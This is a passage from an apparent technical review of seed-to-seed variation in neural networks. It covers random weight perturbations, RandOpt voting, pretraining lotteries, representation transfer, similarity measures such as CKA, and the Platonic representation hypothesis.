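Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for random changes that make a model better. They define solution density as the probability that noise raises the score on a task by at least a margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*].

Here θ is the pretrained weights, *s* is the score, ε is the noise, and σ = 0.001. All the Qwen2.5 models in this experiment had also been instruction-tuned, as had those of Chen and colleagues.

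Their second measure, spectral discordance, concerns whether the same altered models do well on every task. For each task, they rank the altered models by score and then compute the correlation *C* between the rankings for each pair of tasks. With *M* tasks, the discordance is one minus the average correlation:

*D* = 1 − [1/(*M*(*M* − 1))] Σ *Cⱼₖ*, summed over all *j* ≠ *k*.

As a made-up example with two tasks, suppose a model scores 60% in arithmetic and 50% in chemistry, and four random changes give these results:

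| Altered model | Arithmetic | Rank | Chemistry | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 1 | 49% | 2 |
| B | 61% | 2 | 55% | 4 |
| C | 63% | 3 | 46% | 1 |
| D | 66% | 4 | 52% | 3 |

Three of the four models match or beat the original in arithmetic, so δ(0) is 0.75. Only model D gains at least five points, so δ(5 points) is 0.25. In chemistry, δ(0) is 0.5 and δ(5 points) is 0.25. The correlation between the arithmetic and chemistry rankings is zero, so the discordance is 1. It would be 0 if the rankings were identical and 2 if they were opposite. With seven tasks, the maximum is about 1.17, because seven rankings can't all be opposites.

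Gan and Isola tested models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They mapped scores on three mathematical tasks using 1,000 random changes per model, and measured discordance using 500 changes and seven tasks. Four of these tasks were mathematical, and the others were coding, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions.

Both measures rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the share of altered models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target using given numbers, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with size when Gan and Isola counted only altered models that beat the original by at least five points.

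### Lines, waves and answer formats

To find out what creates such a neighbourhood, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. They pretrained one version on a mixture that included straight lines, sine waves, square waves and sawtooth waves, and another on straight lines alone. A third had no pretraining. They then made 1,000 random changes to each and looked for networks that continued a straight line well.

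Without pretraining, small changes to the weights had almost no effect on the predictions, and good solutions were far away. After pretraining on the mixture, different changes produced many different continuations, some close to the right line. The model pretrained only on lines already predicted the line almost perfectly, and changing its weights produced little variety in its predictions.

Varied pretraining data therefore seems to matter as well as size. After pretraining on the mixture, the network's predictions didn't clearly favor one kind of curve, and small changes could tip them towards one kind or another. More pretraining on the right kind of data removed that ambiguity. The experiment compares different pretraining data at one size, so it can't show what happens when a model and its data grow together.

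Some of the variety in language models is superficial. Gan and Isola also built a method called RandOpt, which makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, keeps those that score best on a small set of examples and takes a majority vote of their answers. With 50 models chosen from 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 86.7% on GSM8K. The vote corrected the original model's wrong answer on 12.3% of the questions. On another 19.0%, the original model had found the right number but written it in a form that the strict automatic checker rejected. These formatting differences account for about 61% of the newly accepted answers.

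### Whether the two findings conflict

The noise sizes overlap. Gan and Isola used σ = 0.001 for their measurements, which is inside the range where Qwen2.5-7B kept its mathematics score in the other experiment. Both groups used GSM8K, too. What differs is mostly what they counted:

| | Chen and colleagues | Gan and Isola |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Increased until the model failed | Fixed at σ = 0.001 |
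| Random directions | One for each plotted curve | 500 or 1,000 |
| Tasks | Mostly things the model already did well | Some that it did badly |
| Result of interest | How far scores hold up before they collapse | How often scores match or beat the original |

A wider basin can raise the density on its own. Suppose random noise lowers a small model's score by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Only about one altered model in 2,500 then matches or beats the original. If noise doesn't lower a larger model's score on average, about half of its altered versions match or beat the original, even if their scores differ by only a point or so. Gan and Isola's figures of 60% and 64% are not far above half. Their models also chose words partly at random when answering, so even an unaltered copy would match or beat its earlier score about half the time.

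Discordance may rise for a similar reason. Noise that severely damages a small model probably lowers its scores on every task together, which makes the rankings similar across tasks and keeps discordance low. Once a model is large enough to tolerate the noise, this effect disappears. If the altered models then differed only by chance, their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated and discordance would be close to 1. A high value can therefore mean that the models are true specialists or that they hardly differ. Gan and Isola also sorted the altered models into clusters with different strengths, but they used *k*-means, which returns clusters even when the data has no distinct groups.

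These explanations don't fully explain why gains of five points became more common with model size. If random changes barely affected the scores, such gains should be rare on a large test. The pattern depends partly on the tasks, because a small change in a model's behavior can raise its score a lot when it solves few problems of a kind, but not when it already solves most of them. Gan and Isola add that pretraining averages over many tasks, so its loss can stay flat even where scores on single tasks change.

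The strongest challenge comes from Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They added noise to the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token, instead of to its weights. Each version of the model had its own fixed noise, which made it favour certain tokens in every context. They then selected versions and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt. In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of changing the weights. RandOpt's gains therefore don't require specialists near the pretrained weights, since varied answers, selection and voting can produce these gains from a single network.

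Dufour and colleagues also found that the best single altered version of OLMo-3-7B gained 11 points on the Countdown examples used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones. Chance could produce much of that gap. If each of 200 answers independently had a 68% chance of being correct, the best of 1,000 equally good models would score about 11 points above average. This calculation overstates the effect of chance, because models tend to agree on easy questions.

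The selected models averaged 69.7% on new examples, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen altered models and 67.7% for the original. Blending two selected models halfway gave 69.8%, so they weren't separated by the kind of loss barrier that can separate fine-tuned models. This looks much more like a broad, nearly flat basin than a landscape of separate peaks. But Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out useful structure around larger ones.

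A more directed search leads to a similar conclusion, with one exception. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) used the results of earlier guesses to choose each new one. Among 200 candidates for a 1.5-billion-weight model on GSM8K, scores on the selection examples rose from about 80% to 88% at the top of the ranking, while test accuracy stayed near 68%. The exception was a rare, much better solution near the pretrained weights of a 3-billion-weight model. One of ten runs on Countdown found a solution that scored 34% on the test, while the next best run reached 21%. Later runs did not find it again, even when they searched the same small slice of weight space.

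### Wide and narrow targets

In November 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić offered an explanation for why random changes find some behaviours and not others. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, they suggest that a pretrained model can already do many tasks, and that adapting it mostly means pushing its internal activity in the right direction. To test this, they trained a "shift", one list of numbers per layer, and added the same numbers to the model's activity for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, accuracy averaged 62.0% without the shift and 74.6% with it. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 74.5%.

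They then measured how precise the trained shift has to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they made the shift stronger or weaker and rotated it away from its original direction. The typical behaviour kept at least half its gain at rotations of up to 50 degrees. They defined the width of a behaviour's region as the share of tested strengths and angles that kept at least half the gain.

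On this account, a random change to the weights also shifts the model's activity, and it produces a behaviour if the shift lands in the right region. Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search with 300 changes at each of several noise sizes. They counted an altered model as an expert only if it gained at least 10 percentage points on new examples and still wrote fluently. They found experts for none of the model–behaviour pairs with the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of those with the widest quarter.

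This supports the explanation, but only 12 of the 162 pairs had any expert. The search also found no expert for answering in French, although training a shift for French worked. Density under random noise therefore leaves out solutions that training reaches easily.

Experts also didn't become steadily more common with model size. On GSM8K, Gröger and colleagues retested the 20 altered models that had scored best in each search. For Qwen2.5-3B, 87% of them were experts, compared with 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for the newer Qwen3.6-27B. This doesn't directly contradict Gan and Isola, because these percentages cover only selected models, and an expert must show a large gain, which is harder for a model that already does well. But the trend with size does depend on how large an improvement must be to count.

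### A supply that training may not use

Even if larger models do have more varied solutions near their pretrained weights, fine-tuning runs won't necessarily reach more varied solutions, because the training signal affects which of the available ones a run reaches. The same is true of the solutions added by the extra dimensions of the zero-loss set.

In the two-weight thneeb network, an extreme case, a line of perfect solutions passes close to the starting weights, but two runs from the same start follow the same gradient and end at the same point. Real fine-tuning runs do differ by seed, and the seed probably matters most when the data favour several solutions about equally, as with McCoy's 100 copies of BERT.

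Gröger and colleagues trained shifts for each of the nine behaviours with three seeds and blended pairs of the results. Even the worst blend typically kept 99% of the gain, so the runs had reached one connected region. They also compared the directions in which a shift and LoRA push the model's activity, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.64 across the 17 tasks, compared with 0.06 when LoRA had random weights, so the two training methods found similar directions.

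Random search agreed less closely with training. On GSM8K, the typical similarity between an expert from random search and a trained shift was 0.23. The experts still tended to solve the same new problems as the trained shift, with 1.36 times the overlap expected by chance. The weaker agreement fits the idea that a strong signal selects a narrower range of solutions than the neighbourhood contains, although the two similarity figures come from somewhat different comparisons.

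All of this evidence concerns behaviours that the training examples specify. Two shifts can both make a model answer in French yet produce different answers to a question the training never covered, and a high score along the line between them would not reveal the difference. Gröger and colleagues also did not test whether different seeds gave more similar results in models with fewer solutions nearby. To learn how the number of nearby solutions relates to the set that training can reach, researchers would need to fine-tune models of several sizes with many seeds, measure the density of solutions around each starting point, and compare the fine-tuned models on unfamiliar inputs.

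## Whether separate pretraining runs arrive at the same model

Matching results from one pretrained model leave open whether another pretraining seed would have led to the same behaviour.

Suppose half of all pretraining seeds lead to a model that uses colour more easily than shape, the other half lead to the reverse, and fine-tuning never changes the preference. Ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model will then all share the same preference, so varying only the fine-tuning seed will give an effective number of solutions of 1. Ten runs from ten separately pretrained models will split roughly evenly, so varying both seeds will give about 2.

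The variance of a score across pretraining and fine-tuning seeds is the variance between pretrained models, each averaged over its fine-tuned copies, plus the average variance among the copies of one model. Repeated fine-tuning measures only the second part. To measure the first, researchers have to repeat the pretraining, which few can afford. According to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of open language models, using 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars, so its developers trained each model once.

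### Repeated pretraining of BERT

BERT was small enough to pretrain many times. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies that differed in their starting weights and data order, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. Like Zhong and colleagues, they compared how often two fine-tuned models disagreed when they came from the same pretrained model and when they came from separate ones:

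| Models | Test sentences | Disagreement, same pretrained model | Disagreement, separate pretraining runs | Share due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | Familiar (MNLI) | 7.2% | 10.7% | 33% |
| Largest BERT (Zhong and colleagues) | Familiar (MNLI) | 8.6% | 10.1% | 15% |
| BERT-Base (Sellam and colleagues) | Familiar (MNLI) | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| BERT-Base (Sellam and colleagues) | Unfamiliar (HANS) | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

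The last column gives the share of the disagreement that disappears when both models start from the same pretrained model. In every row, most of the disagreement remains, so the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed.

The HANS row covers only sentence pairs where the usual shortcuts fail. Changing the pretraining seed added 6.4 points of disagreement on these pairs, compared with 3.5 on familiar pairs, but its share of total disagreement was the same. Accuracy on the HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

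The pretraining seed had less effect in the largest BERT than in the smallest. Higher accuracy alone would account for some of this difference, so Zhong and colleagues also compared model sizes on examples of similar difficulty. On MNLI, larger models still varied less between pretraining seeds. On other tasks, the largest model varied less than the second largest, but the smaller sizes followed no consistent order.

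Pretraining matters more for some behaviours. Sellam and colleagues trained each of 25 pretrained models five times to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and scored the results for gender bias. The models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.11. It would have been about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Counting disagreements only compares the models' final choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities that two models give to the next token. For models A and B in a given context, the KL divergence is

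KL(A‖B) = Σ *p*_A(*s*) ln[*p*_A(*s*) / *p*_B(*s*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *s*. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they differ.

Suppose a language has only two tokens, "cat" and "dog". Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then KL(A‖B) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. KL(B‖A) is about 0.31, so their average is about 0.27. Both models give "cat" the higher probability, so comparing only their most likely tokens would show no disagreement.

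Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as minus the average KL divergence over pairs of runs and contexts, so a value closer to zero means that the runs are more alike. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five pretraining seeds per size. They measured convergence on 4,662 tokens of held-out text at many points in training and found four phases:

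1. **Up to about step 16**, the models give every token nearly the same probability. They are alike because none of them has learned anything.
2. **From step 16 to 256**, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They still mostly ignore the context.
3. **From step 256 to 2,000**, they begin to use the context and quickly become less alike.
4. **From step 2,000 on**, the larger models slowly become more alike again.

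The rise in divergence during the third phase is surprising because every model's loss keeps falling throughout it. A made-up example with two contexts, each with one correct next token out of two, shows how this can happen. At first, both models give each token a probability of 0.5, so their average loss is 0.69 and the divergence between them is zero. Then one model learns the first context and gives its correct token a probability of 0.9, while the other does the same for the second context. Each model's loss falls to 0.40, but the average divergence between them rises to 0.44. If each model later learns the other context equally well, the divergence returns to zero.

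In the fourth phase, runs of larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they began. Untrained models all make nearly the same uniform predictions, so two models could be further apart than these runs were.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase begins around the time models form induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training. But the learning rate stops rising at about the same point, which they acknowledge could affect the phases too.

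The reconvergence was also uneven across tokens. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they started. The seed therefore seems to matter most where the training data provide little evidence.

This is some of the most direct evidence that larger models are more alike across pretraining seeds, but it comes from familiar text. Two models that predicted such text perfectly would give the same probabilities, so part of the trend may reflect the larger models' lower loss. Fehlauer and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes at equal loss, and even their largest model is tiny by current standards.

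### Fifty runs and two outliers

The repeated Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine runs to the original at each of the five sizes, for fifty in all. The new runs used different starting weights and shuffled the text into batches differently. The paper concluded that pretraining is largely stable. Average scores differed little between seeds, and simple classifiers could read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity about equally well.

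Models with similar scores still disagreed on many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were all choosing the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions.

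Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training and unusually low final scores. Both were among the ten runs at the largest model size, though two cases are too few to show a trend. The weight statistics of these runs diverged from those of the others long before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

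Fehlauer and colleagues used one of the outliers among their five large models, so it appears in four of their ten pairs at that size. It probably made the large models look less alike than they usually are, so the true trend with size may be stronger than the measured one.

Researchers have also repeated pretraining with larger models, but have mostly compared their scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point on 11 of 13 benchmarks. The other two had fewer than 200 questions each, so chance could explain much of their variation.

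*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much less stable results for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. Both studies found stable scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, so the choice of benchmark may explain some of the difference.

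### The pretraining lottery

None of these studies shows whether differences between pretraining runs cause fine-tuned models to generalise differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested this directly with small transformers trained on an artificial language about geography.

The language describes 5,175 cities, each identified only by a code. A typical statement is "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. There are seven kinds of geometric statement, and none gives a city's coordinates, so a network has to learn something like a map from the relations between cities. Yang and Park pretrained 278 networks, each with six layers of width 128, and changed only the seed.

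They then fine-tuned each network on a new task, which was to find the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth, to within 10 degrees. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the generalisation test mixed cities from the two groups. A network with one consistent map of the world should be able to handle these mixtures, but one that places the two groups inconsistently might not.

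The final pretraining losses of all 278 networks were within 5% of each other. Most networks learned the fine-tuning task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples of the familiar kind. But accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

Yang and Park count a network as generalising if it scores above 0.205, slightly more than the best score among networks whose pretraining text never related the two groups. By that standard, 216 of the 278 networks failed and 62 succeeded, though only three scored 0.40 or more. If we treat failure and success as two solutions, the effective number of solutions is about 1.5. Most seeds led to the same poor result, so a developer who trained only a few networks could easily have missed the ones that succeeded.

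Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of which networks would succeed. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as expected by chance. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each reached the same loss. Accuracy on mixed examples still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

### How much the fine-tuning seed mattered

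To separate the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The pretraining seed explained 90% of the variance in accuracy on mixed examples. However, Yang and Park had chosen these seven networks to cover the whole range of results, which exaggerates the differences between them. In a fairer test, with 43 randomly chosen networks and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance.

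The fine-tuning seed had its largest effect on networks near the borderline. One of them scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.31, while the two poor networks in the first test never scored above 0.10.

Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds and paired each seed's starting weights with every other seed's data order, which required 90 more pretraining runs. A seed's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, although the two seeds it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. They ran each combination only once, but the results suggest that nobody could pick a high-scoring seed by inspecting its starting weights.

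### Copying a lucky network

Yang and Park suspected that the differences came from how the networks represented the cities. They first tested whether a correct map would be enough by feeding each city's true coordinates into the networks' internal activity during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not just from having an extra label for each city.

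Next, they tried to transfer the ability from one of the three best networks to two poor ones. They continued pretraining the poor networks on ordinary text while pulling the activity in their fifth layer towards that of the good network, and kept up the pull during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor networks to match the good network's next-token probabilities instead. The table gives accuracy on mixed examples:

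| Treatment | First poor network | Second poor network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the good network's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its outputs, with five times the weight on matching | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copying its representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs did make the networks' predictions more alike. Each poor network already agreed with the good one on the most likely next token 81% of the time before the copying, and 83–84% of the time afterwards. But the difference that mattered hardly showed up on the pretraining text, much as the four XOR cases don't distinguish the sum network from the difference network.

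Copying the representation worked only partly. Both networks remained well below the good network's score of at least 0.40 and the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates. The pull toward the good network also had to continue during fine-tuning. Without it, the first network's accuracy reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the second reached only 0.10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a better starting point alone would have been enough.

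Yang and Park also used 274 different networks as teachers for one poor network. The poor network tended to be more accurate when its teacher generalised better after fine-tuning with a penalty on changing the teacher's representation (a correlation of 0.70). In a shorter experiment with 29 teachers, the poor network's gains did not correlate with how well the teachers generalised after ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning can damage a useful representation. If so, how well a pretrained network performs depends partly on how much fine-tuning changes its representation.

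### The partial replication in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of the work with the ten public runs of Pythia-160M and the ten of Pythia-410M. They fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then tested whether the models could name the country a person lives in, using people for whom the models had seen only the separate facts. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the 160M runs and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the 410M runs. The 410M runs include the two PolyPythias outliers, which may explain some of their spread.

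Copying a representation from one run to another helped again. The weakest small model rose from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that pulled the model towards its own original representation in the same layer raised it only to 0.26, so most of the gain came from the other run. With the larger models, copying from layers near the output beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from earlier layers added little, and a first attempt that used earlier layers and a stronger pull failed. Copying outputs again had little effect.

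This replicates the copying result better than the lottery. Yang and Park chose the larger teachers by how well they scored when fine-tuned with the penalty on changing representations. Under ordinary fine-tuning, one of these teachers scored 0.30, the same as the weaker of the two models it was meant to improve. They also compared the ten runs of each size using only one fine-tuning seed, so the ranges mix the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

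### Variation at an earlier stage

Yang and Park's experiments support the hypothesis that pretraining moves the variation to an earlier stage instead of removing it. On this view, fine-tuned copies of one model agree because they share a pretraining run that determined most of what could differ between them, and another pretraining run might have determined it differently.

The main strength of their evidence is its causal design. They changed the representation and saw accuracy change with it, while shuffled coordinates and copied outputs had no such effect. A correlation alone between representations and later accuracy could have had many causes. The main weakness is that the networks are tiny, the data are artificial, and the task was chosen to require a single consistent map. Many language tasks may not depend so heavily on one representation.

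Yang and Park also tested only one network size in their artificial world. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the seed mattered most at sizes where some runs succeeded and others failed, and larger networks mostly succeeded. Yang and Park's networks, 22% of which generalised, may be near such a size, and a wider or deeper network might find a consistent map with nearly every seed.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide larger and more realistic evidence for the hypothesis in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They gave the same safety training to models with a billion weights from 75 pretraining runs. The average correlation between the models' patterns of refusal was 0.984 for models from the same run, 0.811 between runs with different seeds, and 0.779 between runs on different data.

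The BERT results don't fit as well, because the fine-tuning seed caused most of the disagreement, even on unfamiliar sentences. One possible reason is that fine-tuning BERT usually adds a new layer with random weights, whereas Yang and Park varied only the order of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may also constrain the solution less on some tasks than on others. The relative effect of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds therefore seems to depend on the task and the training recipe.

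These studies show that separate pretraining runs can leave differences that survive fine-tuning, but they don't test whether pretraining reduces the total variation between networks. Pretraining could remove some of that variation and shift the rest to the pretraining stage. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much networks vary when trained on the final task from random weights with how much they vary when both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds differ.

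The effect of model size is also unclear. Larger BERT and Pythia models differed less between pretraining seeds on familiar text. But no study has yet compared many seeds across a wide range of sizes on unfamiliar inputs, where Yang and Park found the largest differences.

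## Whether larger models share representations and errors

Some of Yang and Park's pretrained networks generalised worse than others partly because of how they represented the cities. If larger models tended to learn the same representation, such differences would become rarer with scale. Researchers have looked for this tendency mainly in published models, which come in many sizes but usually differ in much more than their random seeds.

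### Global and local similarity

Units in two networks have no natural counterparts, so most measures compare which inputs produce similar activity in each network.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs of inputs at once. It first subtracts each unit's average activity, so that only differences between inputs remain. For inputs *i* and *j*, it then multiplies each unit's activity on *i* by its activity on *j* and adds up the products over all units. If the total is *Kᵢⱼ* in the first network and *Lᵢⱼ* in the second, then

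CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the two sets of totals are proportional and 0 if the two networks' activities are uncorrelated. If each network has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activities.

The second measure is local. For each input, it finds the *k* other inputs whose activity is most similar to that input's in each network, and takes the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common. The score is the average share over all inputs.

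As a made-up example, suppose three networks each represent eight words with one unit:

| Word | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lion | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| wolf | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| car | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| van | 21 | 4 | 23 |
| boat | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| ship | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each word has the same nearest neighbour in network A as in network B, so their local score with *k* = 1 is 1. Their CKA is only 0.09, because B puts dogs and wolves near the boats and cars near the cats. Networks A and C both separate animals from vehicles, which gives a CKA of 0.98, but no word has the same nearest neighbour in both, so their local score is 0.

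### Wider networks with different seeds

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained image networks of different widths, in groups of five that differed only in their random starting weights. Their similarity measure, which is more lenient than CKA, looks for weighted combinations of units in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. The wider the networks in a group, the more similar their representations were.

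The more similar groups were also more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between representations was −0.96, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of learning the task better. Another comparison suggests that regularities in the data strongly affect how similar representations become. When Morcos and colleagues trained five networks to memorise the same randomly chosen labels, their later layers differed from each other as much as from those of networks trained on the true labels. The later layers of the networks trained on true labels also differed considerably from each other.

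Adding capacity can also make some layers less alike across training runs. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared image networks of many widths and depths, with ten seeds each, and measured similarity with a version of CKA that corrects for chance. In small networks, matching layers from different runs were about as similar as comparisons within one network would suggest. In very wide or very deep networks, a long series of later layers had nearly the same representation, but that representation differed greatly between runs. Layers outside the series still showed some similarity between runs.

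In these layers, a single direction of activity accounts for most of the variation between inputs, and CKA gives that direction most of the weight. Suppose two networks each have 90% of their variance along one direction, and the activity along it is unrelated between the networks, while the remaining 10% is identical. Their CKA would be about 0.01, even though they share something that may matter for the task. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted some of these layers with little effect on accuracy.

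The unusual layers appeared when a network was large relative to its dataset, and narrower networks also developed them when trained on less data. The finding therefore applies more to large networks trained on small datasets than to language-model pretraining, where the data usually far outnumber the weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often networks with different seeds labelled each image correctly. As networks grew wider or deeper, accuracy rose most on images that many, but not all, of the smaller networks had labelled correctly. The seed therefore mattered less for those images, though accuracy fell on some others. A hundred deep networks and a hundred wide ones had nearly the same average accuracy, but they tended to fail on different images. Two groups of a hundred deep networks differed much less in which images they got wrong.

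### When similar outputs imply similar representations

In the Pythia experiments, larger models with different pretraining seeds gave more similar next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. But their representations need not be more similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have very different representations even when the KL divergence between their output distributions is close to zero.

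Their theory covers the final representation of classifiers and language models. Such a model turns the input into a vector and has another vector for each possible answer. It scores each answer by taking the dot product of the two vectors, then converts the scores into probabilities. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, and their vectors vary in every available dimension, then one model's final representation is a linear transformation of the other's.

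Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. Given a picture of a cat, one model might assign a probability of 0.998 to "cat", 0.0019 to "dog" and 0.0001 to "truck", while another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.005, because both are almost certain of "cat". But the first model's representation of the picture is closer to one that would produce "dog" than to one that would produce "truck", and the reverse is true of the second model.

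Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They rearrange which answer goes with which direction in the second model, then lengthen the answers' vectors in both models, which makes the models more confident. As the length rises from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations stays at about 0.001.

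They found a milder version of this in trained networks. Two image classifiers had almost the same test loss, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. This pair shows that models with nearly equal performance can have different representations, but only the proof covers models with nearly equal outputs.

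A stricter comparison of outputs can guarantee that two models have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so a change from 0.0001 to 0.0019 counts even though both are tiny. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their final representations is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of dimensions. Unrelated representations typically have a dissimilarity of about 1, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/(2*M*). That limit is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.0001 for 4,096. Even their small image classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

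They also trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256, to classify points in a plane, and discarded those with accuracy below 90%. On average, the wider networks were closer by the stricter distance and had more similar representations. The final representation had two dimensions at every width, so a larger representation can't explain the trend.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

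The studies described so far compare networks of one design trained on one dataset. The Platonic representation hypothesis is broader. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models learn from different data or different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, because pictures and sentences, like the shadows, are partial records of the same world.

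"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some training methods teach a model to tell things that occur together from things that don't. In the best solution, the similarity between two things equals, up to a constant, the natural logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, that logarithm is about 1.4. A picture model and a text model would then learn the same similarities if pictures and text both recorded every event in full, but real captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

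Besides the capacity and simplicity-bias hypotheses, Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Because this reason concerns the data, it would apply even to models that stayed the same size.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether models are converging on similar representations. It compared 78 image models by measuring how much their sets of nearest neighbours overlapped for the same images. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared language models with image models, using captions from Wikipedia for the language models and the matching pictures for the image models. The overlap was greater for better language models and for more detailed captions.

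The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. With *k* = 10, this means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model were also among its ten nearest in the other. That is well above chance, which would give about 0.01 for one pair of layers with 1,024 items, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

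### Correcting for size

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons, the first of which is width. For unrelated representations, the usual form of CKA grows roughly with *d*/*n*, the number of units divided by the number of inputs. The local score's chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

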